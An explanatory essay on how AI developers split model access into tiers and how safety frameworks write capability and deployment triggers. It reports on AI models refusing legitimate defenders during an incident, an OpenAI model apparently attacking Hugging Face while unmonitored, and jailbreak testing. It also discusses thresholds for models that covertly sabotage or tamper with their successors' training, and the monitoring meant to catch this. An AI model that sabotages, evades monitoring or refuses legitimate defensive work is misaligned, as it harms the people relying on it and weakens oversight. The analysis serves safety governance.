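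The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that a ban would leave teenagers less prepared for adult life, and says that in a given week nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. Those uses don't require a chatbot that acts like a friend, so a company could continue to support them and remove the riskier features. A ban would also depend on age estimation. Teenagers who got past the age check would be using the adult version, so that version needs reliable crisis referrals whatever the company decides about teenagers.

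## Setting safeguards for consumer, enterprise, government and researcher access

When OpenAI moves a 15-year-old to ChatGPT's teen settings, it changes the rules around the model and leaves the model itself alone. Developers treat other groups of users in a similar way. An access channel is a route by which a class of users reaches a model, such as a consumer app, an enterprise interface or a government contract. On each channel, a developer can choose different:

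- refusals, meaning the requests the model turns down;
- filters that screen requests and answers;
- tools, such as a web browser or somewhere to run code;
- monitoring, including what happens when it finds something;
- data retention, or how long the developer keeps conversations;
- contract terms, which limit what the customer may do with the model.

### Matching the settings to the users

The right safeguards depend on who the users are, what they need, how well the developer can identify them and how much harm misuse could do. A developer can weigh these factors for each channel with the earlier test for blanket refusals, which favours refusing when the harm prevented outweighs the benefit honest users lose.

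Suppose people ask for code that exploits a known software flaw, and each malicious request would cause $20,000 of harm on average. The table gives invented figures for two channels.

| Channel | Malicious requests | Benefit of an honest answer | Refuse if the harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 1 in 1,000 | $1 | $999 |
| Vetted security teams | 1 in 100,000 | $50 | About $5 million |

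The developer should refuse the request in the app but answer it for the security teams, who include fewer attackers and have more use for the code. A request that could help start a pandemic would exceed both limits, so the developer should refuse it everywhere unless its vetting is far better than in this example.

Vetting also changes which attackers remain. Someone who can pass as a security company is probably more skilled than the average person trying to misuse a chatbot, so the harm per malicious request may be higher among vetted users.

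### How OpenAI divides access to Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached its critical threshold for hacking ability. Its plan for a safe release included limiting who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

For ordinary accounts, Astra refuses disallowed hacking requests, and classifiers and later usage reviews provide further safeguards. For accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence, and monitoring takes in more context. OpenAI trained this adjustable limit into the model itself. OpenAI's launch announcements don't explain how it identifies risky accounts, so a security student wrongly classed as higher-risk might not know why Astra has become less helpful.

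At launch, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

That programme, Daybreak, gives vetted security teams fewer refusals and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as finding and patching flaws. According to SiliconANGLE, it doesn't support checking whether a newly discovered flaw is exploitable, which requires Daybreak Red. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities to Blue customers after the alpha test, but had not done so by November. According to an OpenAI help page, only Red customers currently get fewer refusals from Astra.

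| Access | Who can get it | How Astra is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards |
| Higher-risk account | Users whom OpenAI has flagged | Refuses more kinds of request |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Standard safeguards, though some other models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations that test security by attacking it | Fewer refusals, plus access to specialised hacking models |

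Even approved customers start with the standard safeguards. An administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, so reduced refusals don't apply to everything the customer does with the model.

These tiers affect how to read OpenAI's published results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI noted that its Astra results reflected Daybreak Blue access rather than the default product. Since Blue customers now get Astra with its standard safeguards, the scores seem to reflect something closer to Red access.

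Testing a less restricted version makes sense for a capability threshold, because an attacker may get past the restrictions. But a regulator assessing the public release would need to know how much hacking help the default product gives, and scores from the less restricted version don't measure that. OpenAI could publish scores for both versions.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organisations. It describes them as the same underlying model, sold at the same price, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos.

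Fable's classifiers flag requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told of the switch. Honest users flagged by mistake still get an answer, and a flagged attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 was already giving the public.

Anthropic published results for the restricted version. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

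At launch, the classifiers flagged fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average would have been a poor guide for a biologist, because Anthropic was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. If biologists made up 1% of users and the classifiers flagged all their sessions, the average would rise by only one percentage point. Anthropic has since revised the biology safeguards, and says on its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version, that the change substantially reduced false positives.

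Access to Mythos began with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to let organisations use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to protect critical software. Project members got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This applies the rule of least privilege to knowledge, since a vaccine researcher doesn't need help breaking into networks.

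Anthropic has gradually opened the programme to more people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in October the company launched three access tiers for security teams and moved Glasswing's members into one of them, called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the latest version is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

The UK institute's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, ran with safeguards off, so it doesn't show what a Fable customer would see. But Anthropic expects Mythos and Fable to be about equally well aligned because they share a model. A filter designed to catch malicious users may not catch a model that breaks the rules on its own, so evidence of such behaviour in Mythos is a reason to look for it in Fable.

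### Consumer defaults

A developer knows least about the people who use its consumer app. It may have only an email address and a payment card for each of them, and it can't ask everyone why they want to know something. Strict defaults therefore make sense for the rare requests that could do serious damage. The app can also apply different defaults by estimated age, which doesn't require knowing a user's profession or intentions.

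No default safeguard stops every attempt. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests. If classifiers caught nine in ten of the rest and each attempt were independent, an attacker would succeed 0.85% of the time and have a 57% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If OpenAI closed the account after five attempts, that chance would fall to 4%. Monitoring can therefore add a lot of protection even when it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse a given request.

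Closing an account stops an attacker only if they can't easily open another. The developer could verify every user's identity, but that would take anonymity away from hundreds of millions of people to slow down a few. Asking for identification only when someone requests riskier help seems a better compromise.

### Enterprise customers and their data

A developer usually knows which companies it sells to but not what they have built. It may see the text going in and out without knowing whether an answer ends up in a school essay or a hospital record.

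Some safeguards also work differently when software, rather than a person, is using the model. If OpenAI's monitor stops a suspicious action by Astra in ChatGPT or its coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the task ends instead when a company uses Astra through the API, which connects the model to other software. This is probably because there may be nobody available to review the action. A company that uses the model to pay invoices overnight should plan for a task that stops halfway.

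The hardest question is how much data to keep. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want the developer to delete their conversations immediately. But an attacker can split a harmful task into many requests that each look harmless, and a developer that keeps nothing can't examine them together.

With the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee views it. But if an attack lasted three months and no one investigated until the end, most of the evidence from the first two months would be gone.

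Anthropic and OpenAI now seem to be looking for a compromise between zero retention and policing misuse. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described new enterprise safeguards that Anthropic says can protect customers as well as zero retention does while still letting it police misuse. OpenAI requires customers with zero retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they can use its most restricted hacking model. A customer should ask what data either system can still access, since "equivalent to zero retention" could mean several things.

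Developers can use contract terms to restrict access by people they haven't vetted. A bank with access to OpenAI's Daybreak may search its own code for flaws, but it may not resell the access or build it into a product for its clients, because OpenAI knows nothing about them. This rule is hard to enforce, since a request passed on from a client can look identical to one from the bank's staff.

### Government use and the dispute over Claude

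Governments are easy to identify and may need help that nobody else should get. An intelligence analyst might have to study a bomb-making manual that a consumer app would refuse to discuss. OpenAI has had a separate way for governments to apply for Daybreak, according to an OpenAI help page, and Anthropic consulted the US government about who should get Mythos 5.

A developer normally looks for misuse by examining conversations, but its staff can't read classified ones without security clearance. For classified work, it therefore has to rely mainly on the model's refusals and the terms of the contract.

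In 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department clashed over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites a court opinion. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused. In early March, the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

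Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a California judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Under that ruling, the Pentagon may stop using Claude if it dislikes the terms, but it may not tell military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, according to Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

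In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case about another procurement law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

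There are reasonable arguments for letting either the government or the developer set limits on how a military uses a model. A military can't depend on a tool that might refuse an order in an emergency, and elected governments are more accountable than companies for decisions about war. But a developer may know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, and a use can be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it.

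The department could reduce the risk of hidden changes by accepting a fixed version of a model and testing every update before installing it. That would not settle which uses the contract should allow. Vetting the customer doesn't help either, because the concern here is what the customer might do once approved.

A ban on mass surveillance is also difficult to build into a model. A request to match two lists of names looks the same whether an agency is searching for a missing child or tracking protesters. If the model can't distinguish these uses and the developer can't monitor them, the ban depends on the agency's own compliance and on outside oversight, such as courts and inspectors. A developer that can't accept relying on these checks has to turn down the contract, as Anthropic did.

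### Researchers inside the companies

Researchers who test a model's dangerous abilities often need its safeguards turned off, because otherwise they may measure only the safeguards. They may also need information that never leaves the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its model. It also points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which happened earlier in development.

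In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from METR what it called employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

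OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) set out the terms.

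| Company | Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own evidence |
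| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records | One training run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working within OpenAI | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

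OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

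Wide access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted material, so readers know where they have to trust its judgement.

Transluce has negotiated similar protections. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. It is also unpaid for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

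OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they should reveal more about how OpenAI develops models than about how customers use them. An assessor studying how hospitals or banks use Astra would need different data and probably the customers' permission.

### Giving defenders a head start

Access tiers can help defenders as well as keep attackers out. Under differential access, a developer shapes who gets a model's hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. For modest abilities, the developer promotes access, perhaps by publishing the model or subsidising its use. For riskier ones, it manages access by vetting and monitoring users. For the most dangerous, it denies access by default but makes a few exceptions, so some defenders should still benefit.

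Choosing those defenders involves considering both how well they can protect the tool and how much depends on them. A large cloud provider is an obvious early user because it rates highly on both. A small firm that makes security software may not be critical itself but can pass the benefits on to thousands of customers.

It is harder to decide whether a rural water utility should have access to a model that can hack. Many people depend on the utility, but an attacker who broke into its poorly defended network might use the model. It may be safer for a security company to run the model and send the utility a list of flaws and fixes. In the strictest version of this arrangement, one trusted operator keeps the model and runs simulated attacks for everyone else.

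Both developers have moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in its own security product and would soon be in partners' tools. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI has partnerships with 16 security vendors.

A head start helps defenders only as much as they can use it. Suppose a model finds 300 flaws in a utility's systems, and the utility's only engineer can fix five a week. Fixing them all will take more than a year, and until then attackers will have reason to steal the list of unfixed flaws. Such a utility may benefit more from money for repairs than from a better model.

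Restricting a model too tightly also does harm, because honest defenders usually wait for permission while attackers can turn to stolen or open models. A developer that counts only the misuse it prevents will overlook the attacks that defenders could have stopped with access to the model.

### Stolen accounts and weak checks

A vetted account is valuable, so attackers will try to steal or buy one. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a code that software uses to log in. The key worked only for public models, so the attackers probably gained little beyond free use. A stolen key for a model with fewer refusals would be much more serious. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch.

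Stricter identity checks may not address a developer's main weakness. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. A basic check rejects 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants, while a strict one rejects 99% of the attackers and 20% of the honest applicants. Suppose also that thieves take over one in 1,000 approved accounts each year, and that hardware security keys, small devices that users need to log in, prevent 95% of those thefts.

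| | Basic check | Strict check | Basic check with hardware keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers approved | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Accounts stolen in a year | 95 | 80 | 5 |
| Total in the wrong hands | 105 | 81 | 15 |
| Honest applicants refused | 4,995 | 19,980 | 4,995 |

With these invented figures, hardware keys help far more than the strict check and turn nobody away. OpenAI requires individuals to have a hardware key and prove their identity for Daybreak. But a hardware key doesn't protect an API key stored in a company's software. For its most restricted hacking model, OpenAI also checks that API requests come from an approved internet address, which makes a stolen API key harder to use elsewhere.

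Neither measure would stop an employee of the developer or an approved user who sells answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that companies with the most capable models account for internal tools, because these can be less restricted than public products. Monitoring has to cover trusted people too, even though most of its alarms will be false.

### Defenders without access

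Refusals can hurt users who have an urgent, legitimate need. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open model from China.

Requests to analyse an attack can look much like requests to carry one out, so safeguards may block defenders by mistake. Faster vetting would help little if it still took days, because a company under attack can't wait that long. Organisations that expect to need a model's help during an attack should apply for access in advance, and developers could offer temporary emergency access with close monitoring.

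OpenAI generally limits Daybreak Red to businesses and other organisations. An independent volunteer who maintains widely used software can apply for Blue, but normally can't use OpenAI's models with reduced refusals to check whether a reported flaw is exploitable. The rule makes vetting easier because a company leaves more records than a person, but a lot of important software depends on volunteers.

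Money can remove some of these barriers. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to an initiative that prioritises defenders with few resources, such as water systems, local governments and community banks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. But OpenAI tells applicants in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that expressing interest doesn't guarantee funding or model access.

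Whole countries can miss out too. Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing covered about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, so most countries have no member in that group. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company intends to expand it further in the US and overseas. Until then, attackers with similar tools have a reason to choose targets in countries still waiting for access. A private company is also poorly placed to decide which countries' hospitals get protection first, although it may have to if no international body does.

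### Models that no channel controls

Access tiers work only while the developer controls the weights, since anyone can run a published model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Restricting access to Astra prevents harm when it can do something for attackers that no open model can. But if another company's open model does the same job nearly as well, most attackers will use that one, and the restriction mainly burdens honest users, as Hugging Face's experience suggests.

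A developer should therefore loosen a restriction as open models catch up, unless its own version is much cheaper or easier to use. An attacker who needs a team of engineers to run an open model may still prefer a stolen Daybreak account. The developer could find out which restrictions are still useful by giving the same dangerous tasks to its default product, its restricted version and the best open model, and comparing the time and money each takes.

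## Writing triggers that respond to deployment as well as capability

Access tiers, permissions and interlocks protect people only if something triggers a company to put them in place. In a frontier safety framework, the trigger is the "if" half of an if-then commitment, and it is nearly always a capability, though it doesn't have to be. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. The text they agreed to lets them base these on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or "deployment contexts", as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Companies, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to write deployment into a trigger.

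### Systems that people rely on

A usage threshold depends on how people use or rely on a model, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Its threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". The systems must also have a moderate ability to pursue goals by themselves and to hide what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

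The same model could therefore cross the threshold in one organisation but not in another, such as a florist that uses it to answer emails. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves, because those systems could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. Later, it may apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings.

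The water utility's pump agent probably wouldn't meet the threshold either. The utility relies on the agent and gives it control of important equipment, but illness in a town of 80,000 people is not a global catastrophe. The threshold also doesn't quantify "highly" or "extensive". A company could measure reliance by, for example, the share of its code that an AI system writes and no person reads.

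The response this threshold triggers is fairly mild. For systems past it, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic says this argument can be simple at first and rely heavily on what the models cannot do.

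Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if something did go wrong. The report concentrates on use inside Anthropic and considers catastrophic harm from customers' use comparatively unlikely. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for this threat had risen from "very low" to "low".

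METR staff then reviewed Anthropic's argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

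The review was relatively light, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

The usage threshold was useful here because it directed attention to how Anthropic's staff use and monitor the models, which a test of the models alone would not have covered. But if the low rating depends mainly on what the models cannot do, it could become outdated as soon as they improve, even if Anthropic keeps using them in the same way.

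### Capability first, deployment second

Google DeepMind considers "the scope of the deployment" when it decides whether a model's residual risk is acceptable, but only for external releases of models that have reached a capability level for misuse. Its equivalent lists of factors for machine-learning research and misalignment do not include scope, although they cover high-risk uses inside the company.

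A footnote lets Google DeepMind consider deployment earlier, but only to reduce the assessment required. The company may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the residual risk even if the model had reached a capability level. No rule requires extra assessment for an unusually large or sensitive release, since the company deems models below every capability level acceptable.

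Testing the models first saves a lot of work because it quickly rules out many threats, and a developer releases only a few models a year, while its customers may build thousands of products. This order works well for weapons. But the companion app could grow from 50,000 users to 50 million without prompting a closer look, unless the model had already reached a capability level.

### Scoring the intended use

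Some companies consider from the start how a model will be used. NVIDIA's framework gives a model a risk score from 1 to 5 based on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it will act. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, assesses how likely and how severe a harm would be in the settings where its customers use its models.

A scheme like NVIDIA's could give the pump agent a higher score than the drafting tool even though both run on the same model. However, the score's accuracy depends on how well the developer knows the use. NVIDIA publishes the weights of many of its models, and someone who downloads one for customer service can later connect it to a pump. Use-based scoring therefore works much better for a company that works closely with each customer than for one that releases a general-purpose model to everyone.

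### Counting users

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its reach. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

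Reaching 10,000 business users is one criterion among several, so it doesn't by itself determine whether the Commission designates a model. If the Commission does, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

A count of business users can miss a great deal. The companion app has 50 million users a week, but its owner counts as only one business customer of the model's developer, as does the utility. If the developer had no other customers, it would have far fewer than 10,000 business users, and the Commission would have to rely on the other criteria.

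An expert group that advised California's governor in 2025 sorted possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities, or the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. Impact is closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure a new model's impact before its release. The law California passed later that year bases its thresholds on computing power and the developer's revenue.

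User numbers have the advantage that an auditor can check them. They work best as a second trigger, for products that have grown far more than the developer expected.

### Limits on expected harm

A regulator could also limit the harm directly with a risk threshold, which sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

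A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a system can add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Such a threshold automatically accounts for deployment, because users, tools and safeguards all affect that chance. A company can use the same units for different harms, which helps it decide where to spend its safety budget. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to find a risk and then decide that it is acceptable.

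Koessler and colleagues also saw serious problems with risk thresholds. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make them low. Setting a risk threshold also requires deciding how much harm to accept in exchange for the benefits. They therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve.

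Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks. Their method has roughly four steps:

1. Divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale attacks, and split an estimated $500 billion of yearly damage among them.
2. For each kind, estimate how many extra attacks a model would make possible, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do.
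3. Multiply the three figures for each kind of attack and add up the results.
4. Adjust the total for how the developer releases the model.

For account-stealing emails, they start with 80 million attacks a year. They assume that a public model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% to that number, that 12% of the extra attacks would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000:

80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

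Adding up all ten kinds of attack and adjusting for the type of release gives the following totals.

| Type of release | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The comparison is rough because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs are yearly totals. Getting below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what a public API would allow.

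In this calculation, the same model is either 68 times over the limit or well under it, depending on how it is released. But the inputs are illustrative assumptions, as Anterola and colleagues say. They assume that vetting users would cut the damage from the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of what it would be with a public API, and the damage from the most skilled to 9%. The low total for vetted users follows from those assumptions, so it can't show that vetting works. The $500 billion starting point is also uncertain, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

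More seriously, the limit does not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, scams and other common crime. By the same method, a model that could not complete any simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, about 50 times the limit. Companies had already released models like that to the public. The calculation also leaves out how models help defenders, and that help could be greatest against common crime. If defenders halved the damage from common crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

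Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards, regardless of these totals, when a model can complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model released before 2026 had done it.

The details of the proposed trigger still need work, because one lucky run could set it off. To prevent this, the trigger requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the chosen type of interval, any success meets that requirement. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would mean waiting for three successes in ten.

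In biology, they found too little evidence to propose a figure. The expected-harm approach is most useful there for listing what researchers still need to measure.

### The case for capability triggers

A capability trigger can take effect before anyone outside the company has used the model. OpenAI tightened its security around Astra on 7 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September. A trigger based on user numbers or damage could not have taken effect until the model had users.

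The developer can also apply a capability trigger on its own, because it has the model, can run the tests and can delay the release. But to apply a usage threshold to outside customers, it would need information that only those customers have.

A clear test result leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "highly relied on". When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's "High" level for hacking, the company added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic's policy no longer had one for hacking. Anthropic chose to limit access through Project Glasswing anyway, but another company in the same position could have released the model to everyone.

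In practice, people argue about capability triggers too. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold for non-novel weapons, and that the threshold for novel weapons, read literally, already applied to many models. Anthropic has since rewritten that second threshold.

Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data, so the disagreement probably was not due to a lack of information.

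A capability result also depends on how much computing power the testers use. Anterola and colleagues cite research in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance on the simulated attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within the test budget might succeed for a customer who uses ten times as many tokens. The trigger therefore has to specify a token budget, and the developer has to consider whether real users will exceed it.

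Developers can also misjudge capability. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was not monitoring it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule to monitor every model that has tools and might reach an outside network would not have depended on that estimate.

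These problems are good reasons to improve capability triggers but not to drop them, because the triggers still give the earliest warning for weapons and advanced hacking. They don't help with the pump agent or the companion, which could do serious harm without any unusual ability.

### Vague words and ways around them

Every design gives a company some way to avoid triggering it.

| Trigger | Can anyone check it before release? | Easy way to avoid it |
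|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Yes | Test with too little computing power |
| Reliance and access | Only for planned uses | Say that people do not yet rely on the system "highly" |
| Capability first, then scope | Yes | Conclude that the model is just below the level |
| Intended use | Only if the plan is accurate | Describe a harmless use |
| Number of users | No | Split one product into several |
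| Expected harm | Only as an estimate | Choose low figures |

Vague wording makes avoidance easier, and the published frameworks contain a lot of it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

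No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition an outsider could measure. Most also qualified important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. This matters for deployment because customers keep finding new uses.

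The scores involve some subjective judgement, and they measure what companies promise in the documents rather than what they do. The scores also predate the policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps without new research.

Legal penalties may discourage precise promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at 10 million users than a promise to act "as appropriate". Anterola and colleagues want shared minimum thresholds partly for a similar reason, since a company with a clear rule is under pressure to match competitors with vaguer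 ones.

Researchers can sometimes make vague words comparable. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's refers to twice the normal rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's to five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Anterola and colleagues take "several months" to mean three and assume the same normal rate for both. The extra progress, in years' worth of normal progress, is then equal:

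- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1

These thresholds concern the effect models have once researchers are using them, so they show that a trigger can be based on results and still be numerical. But the company would learn it had crossed one only after several months of very fast progress.

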